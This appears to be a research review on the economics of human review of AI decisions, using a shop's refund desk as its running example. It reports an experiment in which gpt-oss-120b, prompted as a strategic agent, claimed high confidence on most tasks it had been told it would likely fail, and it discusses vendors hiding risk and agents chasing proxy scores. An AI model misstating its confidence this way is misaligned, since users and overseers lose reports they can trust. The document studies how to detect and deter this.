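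Arghal and colleagues prove that strategic agents never report honestly in equilibrium. If the user expected every agent to be truthful, she would take a report of high confidence as proof that the task was easy. Easy tasks fail 15 percent of the time, so she would attribute a failure to bad luck. A strategic agent could then claim high confidence on a hard task, collect the fee and keep its reputation. Failures can damage a reputation only if the user already suspects some bluffing, much as audits are worthwhile for a tax authority that can't commit to them only if there is some evasion.

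The agent bluffs more when its reputation is secure. If the user would still trust it after a failure, it bluffs on every hard task. If one failure would end that trust, a bluff earns today's fee but has an 85 percent chance of losing tomorrow's. The agent then bluffs every time only if it puts more than about 46 percent of the total weight on today's fee, and otherwise bluffs some of the time.

An agent may also understate its confidence. After a low report, the user usually does the task herself, so the agent can't fail in front of her. But on an easy task, understating is worth the lost fee only if the user treats a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one. Honest agents make a high report a better sign, because they report high confidence on every easy task. Understating can therefore be worthwhile in equilibrium only if the user thinks that fewer than half of agents are honest.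 Even then, strategic agents also overstate their confidence on some hard tasks.

The user in the game sees the result of every task she delegates, but the shop learns the truth about a refund case when a clerk reviews it, and may never learn about errors in the cases it lets through. A vendor that hides risk therefore has less to fear than the agent does in the game, and understating its confidence wouldn't protect it from scrutiny.

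### What the language model did

Arghal and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, play the agent. They told it its true chance of success on each task, so any false report was a choice, not a poor estimate. They varied how much the user trusted the agent and how much the agent cared about the second task, creating 100 situations, and collected 3,999 valid answers.

The model reported high confidence on 56 percent of the hard tasks, which it had just learned it would probably fail. In 75 of the 100 situations, it reported high confidence on at least half of the hard tasks. It reported easy tasks correctly 98 percent of the time.

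The model could have earned more by bluffing more often. In situations where the best strategy under the theory is to bluff on every hard task, it bluffed on about 72 percent of them when the first fee mattered most. On average, it estimated a 68 percent chance that the user would act on a high report, although she was certain to do so. It also acted as though one failure could ruin its reputation in cases where one failure could not.

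In a second experiment, Arghal and colleagues used real mathematics questions, and the model had to estimate its own chances of success. They asked each question once on its own and once inside the game.

| | Asked on its own | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82% | 86% |
| Answers correct | 73% | 67% |
| Correct when stated confidence was 90% or more | 87% | 74% |
| Gap in confidence between right and wrong answers | 29 points | 14 points |

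The model was already overconfident before the game gave it an incentive to be. The game doubled the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, and halved how much its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The model also answered fewer questions correctly, which Arghal and colleagues couldn't explain, so only part of the extra overconfidence clearly comes from its reports.

In the first experiment, a user who believed the model's reports would lose 68 percent of what she would gain by working with an honest agent instead of doing everything herself. Of this loss, 71 percent comes from information that the reports no longer contain. Even a user who knew exactly how often the model bluffed couldn't recover it, because she couldn't tell which high reports were true. She could recover the other 29 percent by adjusting her decisions, as the shop does when it moves its threshold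 to 8 percent.

About 48 percent of the total gain is therefore unrecoverable. Arghal and colleagues measured only the first round, so this figure depends on their assumption that every strategic agent bluffs on every hard task in the second. About two thirds of the believing user's loss occurs in that second round.

### What a prompted role can show

The prompt described the model as a strategic agent that should maximize its payoff and whose signal didn't have to match the truth. A high report on a hard task was a reasonable way to follow those instructions. The 56 percent is therefore not an estimate of how often gpt-oss-120b, or any other system in use, misstates its confidence without such a role.

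The bluffing rate also depends on the wording of the prompt. It ranged from 56 to 86 percent across five versions that described the same game but differed in how much they explained and what the model had to work out first. All five rates are high, so the direction of the result seems solid for this model, but the exact size doesn't.

The experiment is more informative about vendors. A vendor could put a similar instruction in the hidden text that steers its program, and the results suggest that the program would follow it without being told how to bluff. The results also show that a program can have an accurate estimate and report a different one, so good calibration in a laboratory test doesn't guarantee honest reports at the refund desk.

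Whether ordinary training produces the same behavior is a separate question. Arghal and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which training on users' approval made models manipulative or flattering. These results make the concern reasonable, but a shop would need evidence about its own program.

### Paying for honest confidence

The user in the Confidence Game can't reward accurate reports, but a shop or a developer can. A *proper scoring rule* is a payment formula under which a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting its true estimate. A common one charges a penalty of K times the squared difference between the reported risk and the outcome, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. If the true risk is q and the report is r, the average penalty is

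K(r − q)² + Kq(1 − q).

The reporter can't change the second term, so it does best by reporting r = q. Shading the report by 4 percentage points adds K × 0.04² to the average penalty.

This works as long as the reporter cares only about the penalty. The guarantee can fail when the reporter has a stake in the decision, as Arghal and colleagues note in their review of this research. A vendor that earns a dollar by avoiding a flag will shade its reports if the extra penalty is less than a dollar. With K at 625 dollars, it will shade them by up to 4 points. Limiting the shading to 1 point requires a K of 10,000 dollars.

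The shop also needs to know the outcome to apply the penalty. If clerks open only 5 percent of unflagged files, the penalty on those files has to be 20 times as large to have the same average effect. To limit shading to 4 points, K would have to be 12,500 dollars, and an error in a file reported at 6 percent would cost the vendor about 11,000 dollars. Few vendors would accept that for a fee of one dollar. Paying for justified flags as well would remove most of the vendor's incentive to shade its reports, and a small penalty could then keep them accurate.

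Scoring rules suit training better because the developer can train on old cases with known outcomes and score every one, and points cost nothing. But if the developer gives the program extra points for avoiding flags, the same conflict will return in training.

### Signs of manipulation in the data

If a vendor understates risk only when that brings a request under the threshold, unusually many reports will fall just below it. Economists call this pattern *bunching* and look for it in tax returns, where people may report incomes just below the level at which a higher rate starts. In the graded refund example, honest reports would put about 500 requests a day in each percentage point of risk. If the vendor understates risk by up to 4 points to get under a 10 percent cut-off, about 2,500 requests a day will appear between 9 and 10 percent and almost none between 10 and 14.

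This test takes little work because no one has to open a file. If the vendor reported honestly, the count would usually vary by only about 20 requests from day to day, so an excess of 100 would stand out. The vendor would produce that excess by shading just 5 percent of the cases it could profitably shade.

Real risks are rarely spread evenly, so a pile of reports near the threshold might have an innocent cause, most likely rounding. In the mathematics experiment, 94 percent of the model's reports inside the game were multiples of 10 percent, and the model reported complete certainty in 56 percent of them. A shop should therefore choose a threshold such as 9.3 percent, where rounding wouldn't produce a pile. It could also give odd-numbered and even-numbered orders different thresholds, as in the test of checking rates, and see whether the pile moves with them.

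Training might lead a program to lower every report by the same amount, which bunching wouldn't reveal. A calibration check on one day's 400 random files would raise serious doubt about such a program. If every report were 4 points too low, with a minimum of zero, the reports would imply about 14 errors in those files, but the clerks would find about 28.

The same comparison is much worse at detecting a vendor that understates the chance of error only near the threshold. About 11.5 percent of the files reported as having a 9 to 10 percent chance of error would contain one, and the clerks would need to open roughly 1,400 of these files to distinguish that from an honest rate. The shop therefore needs both tests.

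A mismatch with outcomes doesn't show why the reports are wrong, since a program can be overconfident without misreporting its estimates. The shop can copy the mathematics experiment by having the program score the same files twice, once in normal use and once with instructions that don't mention flags, fees or reviews. If the reported risks are lower in normal use, the program is responding to the consequences of its report. If both sets are equally low, the cause may be an honest error, a habit from training or a file altered before the program read it. Only evidence from outside the file, such as the courier's record, can reveal an alteration.

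## Reviewers who miss errors or check too little

Every test for manipulation compares the program's reports with what the clerks find, so it works only if the clerks notice the errors in front of them. Suppose that a clerk who opens a file containing an error catches it with probability r. A review then prevents a loss of rqL on average instead of qL, and it is worth its cost only when

rqL > c, or equivalently q > c/(rL).

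Take the shop with 10,000 requests a day, honest risk scores spread evenly from 0 to 20 percent, 5-dollar reviews and 50-dollar errors.

| Errors caught, r | Threshold | Share reviewed | Errors left per day | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 50% | 250 | $3.75 |
| 80% | 12.5% | 37.5% | about 510 | $4.44 |
| 60% | 16.7% | 16.7% | about 820 | $4.92 |
| 50% | 20% | 0% | 1,000 | $5.00 |

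Worse reviewers should therefore get fewer files. The opposite holds for random checks, where a shop whose clerks miss half the bad cases has to check twice as often to deter the vendor. Here the scores are honest and the only purpose of a review is to correct mistakes. If a shop kept its threshold at 10 percent with clerks who caught half the errors, it would pay $5.63 per request, more than if it reviewed nothing.

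Clerks can also introduce errors. If they catch 80 percent of errors but wrongly change 2 percent of correct decisions, and each wrong change causes the same 50-dollar loss, the threshold rises to 14.6 percent and the reviewed share falls to 27 percent.

If the clerks' only mistake is to miss errors, the shop can find the right cut-off without knowing r. At the correct threshold rq equals c/L, so clerks should correct 10 percent of the files just above it, whether they catch every error or only four in five. But if the clerks become careless, they correct fewer files, the shop raises its threshold, and the figures look just as they would if the program had improved. Calibration checks are misleading for the same reason: if the program's average risk estimate is 5 percent and the true average is 10 percent, the program will seem perfectly calibrated to a shop whose clerks catch half the errors.

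*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) includes r in a simulation of SNAP, the US food assistance program. It assumes that reviewers correct 80 percent of the real errors that an AI system flags. If they correct only 60 percent, reviewing flagged cases alone brings 17 jurisdictions to the target. The same number reach it if reviewers still correct 80 percent but the system flags 60 percent of detectable errors instead of 80, so in this simulation a weaker reviewer lowers the count about as much as a weaker detector.

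### When the reviewer chooses how hard to look

So far r has been a fixed property of the clerk. Huang and colleagues let the worker choose it. Their worker can do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI system, and after delegating can put any effort s, from 0 to 1, into checking the result. The chance of detecting an error is

φ(s) = 1 − e^(−αs),

where α measures how good the worker is at finding errors. With α at 2, half effort catches 63 percent of errors and full effort catches 86 percent, so the second half adds much less than the first. A worker who finds an error redoes the task. If the AI system succeeds with probability p_a and the worker with probability p_w, a delegated task comes out right with probability

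p_a + (1 − p_a) φ(s) p_w.

The worker weighs this against the effort involved and ends up in one of three regimes:

- manual work, for people who work quickly by hand and are poor at finding errors;
- delegation without checking, for people who are slow by hand and poor at finding errors;
- delegation with checking, for people who are good enough at finding errors to make the effort worthwhile.

Behavior jumps between these regimes because, for any given level of checking, the worker's payoff is linear in the share of tasks delegated. The payoff is therefore highest at one extreme, so the worker delegates everything or nothing.

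In an example from Huang and colleagues, a small increase in the effort a task takes leads a worker to stop doing it by hand and delegate all of it to an AI system unchecked. The worker succeeds 75 percent of the time and the AI system 65 percent. A success instead of a failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, which also bears 30 percent of the burden of the worker's effort. A worker who is poor at finding errors loses 10 percentage points of success by delegating, which is worth 1.4 units to the worker. If the task takes 1.3 units of effort by hand, the worker does all of it by hand. If it takes 1.5, the worker delegates all of it unchecked, and the institution's success rate falls from 75 percent to 65.

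Now suppose the institution buys a better system, which raises the AI's success rate from 65 to 70 percent. Delegating costs the worker only 0.7 units in lost success, so someone who used to do the work by hand, at a cost of 1.0 unit, now delegates without checking. This worker's success rate drops from 75 to 70 percent even though the system has improved. The value to the institution falls from 7.2 to 6.2 units, below the example's minimum standard of 6.4.

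The worker has less at stake than the institution, which explains the drop without assuming that the worker is lazy or misinformed about the system's accuracy. The drop has a limit, because once the system succeeds more often than the worker, unchecked delegation is better than manual work for both the worker and the institution. The danger is greatest when the system is much faster than the worker and nearly as accurate.

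Huang and colleagues show that the jumps become smoother if delegating gets harder as the worker delegates a larger share of the work. They also show that workers who overrate the system delegate too much. The main pattern holds under both changes.

### One radiologist and 38 cases

Huang and colleagues apply the model to one clinician from a dataset of chest X-ray readings. A reading counts as a success only if it matches expert labels on all 14 conditions. Over 38 cases, the clinician succeeded at a rate of 0.447 alone, the AI system at 0.368, and the clinician with access to the system's output at 0.395. Putting these rates into the success formula gives a detection probability of

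φ = (0.395 − 0.368) / ((1 − 0.368) × 0.447) ≈ 0.093.

The clinician also took about a third less time with the system than without it. On these figures, the assisted clinician performed slightly better than the AI system but worse than when working alone.

Huang and colleagues fit α and the other parameters to the data. Any clinician's figures within the right range would give some value of α, so the exercise could hardly have contradicted the model. They call it a mapping from data to parameters "rather than an empirical validation".

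The estimated detection rate is also fragile. The three success rates correspond to 17, 14 and 15 cases out of 38, so the estimate of 0.093 depends on a single extra success, the difference between 14 and 15. One more success would have doubled it, and one fewer would have reduced it to zero. The formula also assumes that the clinician only corrects the system's mistakes, but the clinician may have fixed several readings and spoiled several others. The fitted model places this clinician in the manual-work regime, even though the study supplied the AI output in the assisted sessions. A real test would estimate α from some cases and use it to predict what the same person does on other cases when free to choose.

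### What people missed in an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes three studies of how people check Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent leaves a trace, a record of its steps with explanations and screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could intervene. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect tuna recipes and 10 of 12 attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. One person believed a log that listed three items in the shopping cart when there were two.

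The second study tested three summaries of the trace. Participants recognized a wrong answer 39 percent of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with text linked to screenshots, and 65 percent with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The ranking is tentative because the tasks differed between displays, but the participants' explanations are more informative. Several accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows a reasonable plan clearly while hiding a mistake in carrying it out.

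The third study built the checklist into the full trace and compared this new display with the old one. Each participant judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 72.9 percent with the old display and 77.1 percent with the new one, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The reported averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. They also imply that participants rejected two correct answers with the old display and none with the new one, which accounts for the whole gain.

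When participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the old one. The sample is small and the confidence interval only just excludes no effect, but an increase is plausible because the checklist relied on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the participant saw a green check mark beside it. Participants also tended to verify the easy parts, such as arithmetic, and overlook mistakes elsewhere. They could use the browser with both displays, and many redid the task themselves, which may have made accuracy similar across the two.

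People did find errors faster with the new display, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. That lowers c without raising r. A shop choosing between displays should therefore test them on files with known errors, because asking clerks which one makes them feel surer could lead to the wrong choice.

### When errors are rare

In the browser studies, at least half of the answers participants judged were wrong. A clerk randomly checking an honest vendor's files may see no errors for days, and people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

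*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10 percent of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed an average of 51.1 percent of those images, even though they knew in advance how common they were. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common.

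Adding reviewers did not help. If each of three people catches an error with probability r, independently of the others, a majority catches it with probability

r³ + 3r²(1 − r),

which is lower than r whenever r is below one half. At r = 0.489, it is 0.484. In the experiment, majority votes among seven students missed more cancerous cells than a single student did. A shop could instead reopen a file whenever either of two clerks objects, which would raise the catch rate to about 74 percent if their misses were independent. But people working under the same conditions tend to miss the same things, and the rule would also produce more false alarms.

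Silent errors cause similar problems in software. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that produced correct code, code with a defect that passed the available checks, or code that visibly failed. Participants easily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Many ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect. In interviews before the experiment, one AI user said that a citation to a nonexistent article had reminded them to check more carefully. The interviews did not establish whether such care lasts, so a shop should not rely on an occasional alarming error to keep its clerks careful.

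### Seeing the system's answer first

Reviewers usually see the decision before they judge it. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a category that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 percent correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent. Expertise reduced the effect of wrong suggestions but did not remove it. The researchers made up the suggestions, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, so the figures do not measure how often doctors make errors by following a real system.

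Advice can also make people less likely to admit doubt. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment, with no money at stake, in which participants declined to answer 35 percent of the time without AI advice and 1 percent with it. A clerk who would have asked a colleague about an unclear photograph may approve it once the program has given an answer.

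The order of information seems to matter too. *First Impressions* (2026) compares AI summaries with user reviews of products and finds that the summaries sway people's ratings more when they come first, while the influence of the user reviews does not depend on their position. This result supports letting clerks read the customer's file before they see the program's decision, although rating a product is very different from finding an error.

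### Paying for care

Paying clerks for being right can remedy low effort, but it becomes expensive when the program makes few errors. Suppose that catching a share r of errors costs a clerk 2r² dollars' worth of effort per file. When r is 0.8, extra care costs the clerk 3.20 dollars per unit of r, so the shop has to make it worth that much to keep r there. If the shop pays a reward R for every file that ends up right, extra care matters only when the program has made an error. With errors in a share q of files, qR must therefore equal 3.20. R is 20 dollars when 16 percent of files contain errors and 200 dollars when 1.6 percent do. The shop pays it on nearly every file, including those that were right before the clerk opened them.

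Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version of this. If pay depends only on whether the final answers are right, the payment needed to sustain any fixed level of effort grows without limit as AI errors become rare. With a simple reward for each correct answer, this payment grows at least in proportion to 1/q.

Their solution is to plant errors in a known share of files and pay a bonus for each one caught. If 5 percent of files contain a planted error, a bonus of 64 dollars gives the clerk the same 3.20-dollar incentive, whatever the program's accuracy. The bonuses cost the shop an average of 2.56 dollars per file. Added to the 5-dollar cost of a review, this would raise the threshold to 19 percent, so bonuses of this size suit files with much more than 50 dollars at stake. The planted errors can also make the shop's promise to check files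 more credible.

A bonus for each real error corrected would cost the same 2.56 dollars on average, because the shop would pay it only when the program had been wrong. The proof does not cover this bonus, because it allows pay to depend on whether the answer is right but not on whether the clerk changed it. In practice, the shop would have to confirm every correction, and when errors are rare, a clerk's pay would depend heavily on luck.

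The shop can also pay reviewers for their checking effort if it can observe that effort. In the example from Huang and colleagues, a worker delegates a task that costs 1.5 units to do by hand, and the worker's skill at finding errors, α, is 0.2. A reward of 0.2 units for each unit of checking effort raises this worker's detection rate from 11 to 20 percent, and the institution gains about three times what it pays out. But effort is hard to observe. A clerk paid by the minute can leave a file open during lunch, and the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* were often busy without looking in the right place. It would be better to pay for something that only a real check produces, such as the delivery condition copied from the courier's record.

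Some experimental evidence supports raising the stakes for accuracy. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, participants with AI advice were more accurate when money was at stake, because they overrode the advice more often. But the share who declined to answer rose only from 1 to 7 percent, so most of the lost willingness to admit doubt did not return.

### Hiding the answer

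Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend that reviewers record their own view before they see the system's. This prevents the system's advice from shaping their first judgment and leaves a record of disagreements for later study.

Recording reviewers' own judgments before showing them a program's advice may not protect their second judgments. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a pathology experiment that recorded experts' assessments first without AI advice and then with it. On average, the experts moved about halfway toward the advice (0.51 on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it). That is sensible when the advice is good, but it also moves them halfway toward bad advice. When a clerk and the program disagree on a file, a shop could send it to a second clerk instead of asking the first to reconsider.

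Hiding the program's decision also makes a review slower, because the clerk has to decide the case from scratch. Suppose hiding it raises r from 60 to 90 percent and the cost of a review from 5 to 8 dollars. If an error costs 50 dollars, the shop's cost per request rises slightly, from 4.92 to 4.94 dollars. If an error costs 200 dollars, the same change saves about 3.40 dollars a request. The shop should therefore hide the program's decision on large refunds and show it on small ones.

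### Fewer files for each clerk

The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* relied more on the AI advice under time pressure. This matters for the size of the queue, because a shop can review more decisions without hiring anyone by giving clerks less time for each.

Suppose clerks catch 80 percent of errors when they read 3,000 files a day, but 50 percent when they read 5,000. They would catch about 408 errors by reading the riskiest 3,000 files, which are 30 percent of decisions, but only 375 by reading the riskiest 5,000, which are 50 percent. These catch rates are invented, but an organization can measure its own by planting errors in the files and varying the daily load.

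Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for review times that don't increase for more complex work. They also recommend breaks and rotation between tasks. They warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may adapt to the measure instead of doing the job better. A clerk who knows short reviews count against them can easily make every review longer.

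### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

Planted errors are the most direct way to measure r. If clerks catch 70 of 100, r is probably between 60 and 80 percent. With only 20 planted errors, the range is about twice as wide. The shop can then estimate how many errors the clerks missed in real files. If they corrected 525 errors among 5,000 flagged files and r is 70 percent, those files contained about 750 errors, and the clerks missed about 225 of them.

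The planted files have to resemble real ones. If the shop builds them from known mistakes, it leaves out the kind that nobody has noticed, and its estimate of r will be too high. It should plant errors separately among flagged and unflagged files, because clerks may read a flagged file more carefully. It also has to remove all the planted errors, including those the clerks miss, before any money moves.

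Planting errors to measure how many reviewers miss also changes how many they miss, because it makes errors more common. Epping and colleagues used this effect to reduce misses in a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images. Cancerous cells always made up 20 percent of the unlabeled images. Raising their share from 20 to 50 percent among the known-answer images, which gave people feedback, led people to miss fewer cancerous cells in the unlabeled ones. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses, and correcting the pooled probabilities for systematic bias improved the results further.

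A refund desk could give its clerks regular practice files, half of them wrong, with immediate feedback. But a catch rate, r, measured during a month when the shop plants many errors applies only while the planting continues. If the shop stops, errors become rare again and r will probably fall, but without planted errors the shop can't measure the drop.

Having two clerks read the same files is a way to check them without planting errors. Suppose one finds 60 errors and the other 50, with 40 in common. The first clerk caught 40 of the second clerk's 50, which suggests an r of 80 percent. The files therefore probably contained about 75 errors (60 divided by 0.8), of which the two clerks found 70. This estimate assumes that their misses are unrelated. If both accept the same plausible photograph, they will both miss that error, and the true total will be higher than 75.

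## How much review results when each organisation chooses for itself

Practice files, bonuses and second readings all cost money, and a shop will pay for them only to the extent that mistakes hurt the shop itself. In the example so far, the shop has borne the whole loss from errors, but other people often bear some of it. The shop loses money when the program pays a refund that was not due, but when the program wrongly refuses one, the customer loses the money and the shop suffers only if that customer stops buying.

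From here on, let s be the share of the error loss that falls on the organisation that decides whether to review. A review saves that organisation sqL on average, so it reviews a case only when

sqL > c, or equivalently q > c/(sL).

Suppose a wrong refusal does 60 dollars of harm, including 12 dollars of lost business for the shop, and a review costs 4 dollars. If everyone's losses count, refusals with more than a 6.7 percent risk of being wrong are worth reviewing. The shop counts only its own losses, so it reviews only refusals with a risk above 33 percent. It still reviews approved payments with a risk above 6.7 percent, because it bears the whole loss when an approval is wrong.

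In the larger shop, with risks spread evenly from 0 to 20 percent, 5-dollar reviews and 50-dollar errors, a lower s has these effects:

| Share of loss borne, s | Threshold | Share reviewed | Cost to the shop per request | Cost to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 50% | $3.75 | $0 | $3.75 |
| 80% | 12.5% | 37.5% | $3.44 | $0.39 | $3.83 |
| 60% | 16.7% | 16.7% | $2.92 | $1.39 | $4.31 |
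| 50% | 20% | 0% | $2.50 | $2.50 | $5.00 |

A shop that bears half the loss reviews nothing. If it bears 80 percent of the loss, the total cost rises by only 8 cents, because the first files it stops reviewing are those just above 10 percent, which were barely worth reviewing.

A shop that bears only a share s of the loss has the same thresholds as one whose clerks catch only a share r of errors, since s replaces r in the formula. But a shop with poor clerks is right to review less, because its reviews achieve less, while a shop that bears half the loss skips some reviews that would save more in total than they cost.

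### Better programs can leave more errors

If the shop that bears the whole loss gets a better program, with risks of error from 0 to 10 percent instead of 0 to 20, the threshold stays at 10 percent. The shop then reviews nothing, although 5 percent of its decisions are wrong.

| Highest risk | Errors before review, per day | Share reviewed | Errors left per day | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
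| 20% | 1,000 | 50% | 250 | $3.75 |
| 15% | 750 | 33% | 333 | $3.33 |
| 10% | 500 | 0% | 500 | $2.50 |
| 5% | 250 | 0% | 250 | $1.25 |

The program makes half as many errors as before, but twice as many reach customers, because the clerks no longer correct any. The program has to halve its errors again before customers see as few as they did at the start. The shop is better off at every step, since it saves more on clerks than it loses to the extra errors.

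The better program may leave customers worse off. If they bear a fifth of each loss, their cost rises from 39 to 50 cents a request, while the shop's falls from $3.44 to $2.00.

Review comes back if the stakes rise. Suppose the shop trusts the better program with larger refunds, so that an error costs 100 dollars. The threshold drops to 5 percent and the clerks again read half the files. For evenly spread risks up to a maximum of q_max, the reviewed share is

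1 − c/(s · L · q_max),

or zero if this is negative. Halving the highest risk therefore has the same effect on the reviewed share as halving the stakes, halving the shop's share of the loss or doubling the cost of a review. Whether people stay involved as programs improve depends on whether organisations raise the stakes faster than the errors fall.

### Paying for every decision or only for flagged ones

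Some models leave out the flag and charge the cost of a review to every decision. The organisation can then only review everything or nothing, and it compares c with the average loss instead of the loss on each file. For a shop that bears the whole loss, the two assumptions give different paths:

| Highest risk | Share reviewed if the choice is all or nothing | Share reviewed by exception |
|---|---|---|
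| 40% | 100% | 75% |
| 30% | 100% | 67% |
| 20% | either | 50% |
| 15% | 0% | 33% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% |

Human review ends in both columns. An organisation that must review every file or none stops all at once, when the average file is no longer worth opening. One that reviews by exception gradually opens fewer files, until even the riskiest isn't worth opening.

This matters for formal models in which competition drives people out of decisions. Suppose rival shops each bear 60 percent of the loss. If the choice is all or nothing, a shop that keeps its reviewers pays 5 dollars a request and one that drops them pays 3, a gap that would probably decide who survives. But a shop that reviews the riskiest half, which is the best amount for everyone together, pays 3.25 dollars. The cheapest policy for the shop is to review 16.7 percent, at 2.92 dollars. Competition therefore still pushes review below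 the best amount, but not to zero, and a shop saves only 33 cents a request by cutting back.

A model that applies a cost to every decision is still right when nobody has a usable risk score. It is also more accurate when reviewers must be on duty whether or not files arrive. A clerk who costs 320 dollars a day and reads 80 flagged files costs 4 dollars a file. If the flags fall to ten a day and the organisation can't give the clerk other work, each review costs 32 dollars, and the organisation may well drop the last ten reviews together.

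Expensive checks can lead organisations to wait rather than act unchecked. In *Civilizational Metamaterials*, Orban (2026) lets each party choose whether to act without checking, check and then act, or wait. Checking costs the same for every claim. If a check costs more than the expected benefit and acting without one is too dangerous, everybody waits. Orban's example is an environmental agency that used to receive 200 permit applications a year, each needing about 40 hours of an analyst's time, and now receives 2,000 that all look equally good.

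The stalemate depends on the applications looking alike. Suppose a sound permit is worth 50 units, an unsound one costs 50, a check costs 25 and 40 percent of applications are sound. Approving without checking loses 10 units on average and checking loses 5, so the agency waits. If a score could split the applications into two halves, one 70 percent sound and the other 10 percent sound, the agency could approve the first half unchecked and gain an average of 20 units per application.

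### When reviewers learn by doing the work

The cost of a review has been a fixed number so far, but automation itself may raise it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy with tasks that range from easy to hard to automate. Firms automate a task when an AI agent can do it for less than the human wage. The cost of verifying the result is

w · t / S,

where w is an expert's wage, t is the time before the true outcome shows, and S is the stock of human experience. A faulty line of code may show up in milliseconds, a bad investment only after years. People verify the tasks for which this cost is below a fixed budget, B.

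More computing power lets firms automate more tasks, but it doesn't add to human experience. Suppose people can afford to verify 60 percent of tasks, and that this share is the same for easy and hard tasks. When firms have automated half of all tasks, 20 percent of all tasks are automated but too expensive to verify. When firms have automated everything, that share rises to 40 percent.

Experience also fades unless people renew it through routine work or deliberate practice. In the model, the stock settles at

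S = (routine work + practice) / rate of loss.

If automation halves the routine work and nobody adds practice, S eventually halves and every verification costs twice as much. At the refund desk, a rise in c from 5 to 10 dollars would end review, even though the program would make as many errors as before. Catalini and colleagues call this process the missing junior loop, because firms first automate the tasks that used to give junior staff their experience.

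A shop that stops training junior clerks saves their wages now, but the later shortage of good reviewers raises costs for every shop that hires, which is a second kind of external loss. The shortage also makes a fall in review harder to reverse. When the stakes doubled, the refund desk could bring its clerks back only because it could still find people who knew the work. How serious the shortage is depends on how quickly reviewers lose their skill, which the model takes as given.

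The fixed budget is a weaker part of the argument. At the refund desk, the budget for checking a file is qL, which falls as the program improves. In the model, the budget B is fixed, and every task that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify falls in a "Runaway Risk Zone". Some of those tasks could have so few errors that checking them would waste money. Catalini and colleagues partly allow for this by making the resulting harm proportional to how far the agents' goals differ from people's.

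### When everyone else delegates

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, treats the choice between checking AI output and using it unchecked as a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Hila's players are individual users, and the paper assumes the order of their payoffs. The external-loss condition shows when organisations would face the same game.

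Suppose two shops sell through the same marketplace, and an error by either costs each of them 25 dollars, because customers lose trust in both. Each shop has a file with a 15 percent risk of error, and a review costs 5 dollars. One shop's average cost is then:

| | The other shop reviews | The other shop doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| This shop reviews | $5.00 | $8.75 |
| This shop doesn't | $3.75 | $7.50 |

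Skipping the review saves a shop 1.25 dollars whatever the other shop does, so neither reviews and each pays 7.50 dollars instead of 5. This dilemma arises only for files with a risk between c/L and c/(sL), here 10 to 20 percent. Below 10 percent, neither shop should review, and above 20 percent, each reviews out of self-interest. The range is wider when each shop bears a smaller share of the loss.

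Hila describes three ways in which a population of users might settle down. In delegation lock-in, careful users stop checking because everyone else works faster. In stratified assurance, a lasting minority keeps checking. In high-integrity provenance, institutions impose rules about disclosure, sources and audits. For lock-in, the value of a method that n people use is

P(n)/C + rn,

where P is the quality of the results, C is the effort they take and r measures the benefit of working the same way as others. Beyond some level of use, quality falls because errors spread and people lose the ability to judge the results. But the second term keeps rising, so people may stay with a method that has become worse.

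For example, suppose quality per unit of effort is 1.0 when few people delegate and 0.7 when everyone does, careful work gives 0.9, and sharing a method with everyone adds 0.5. If everyone delegates, each person gets 1.2, and a single person who switches to careful work gets 0.9. If everyone works carefully, each person gets 1.4, and a single person who switches to delegating gets 1.0.

With these numbers, lock-in is a coordination problem rather than the prisoner's dilemma Hila presents, because careful work would also last once everyone had adopted it. A temporary rule could therefore move everyone to the better outcome and then lapse. The two shops on the marketplace, by contrast, would go back to skipping reviews as soon as the rule ended.

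### Why owners might verify too much

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, owners don't always buy too little verification, which means hidden tests that keep an AI agent from chasing its proxy score. An owner pays for the tests in advance and bears the lost production when the firm's own agent wastes computing capacity. Waste at any firm also raises the chance of a common loss that destroys part of every firm's output, but no owner takes that effect into account.

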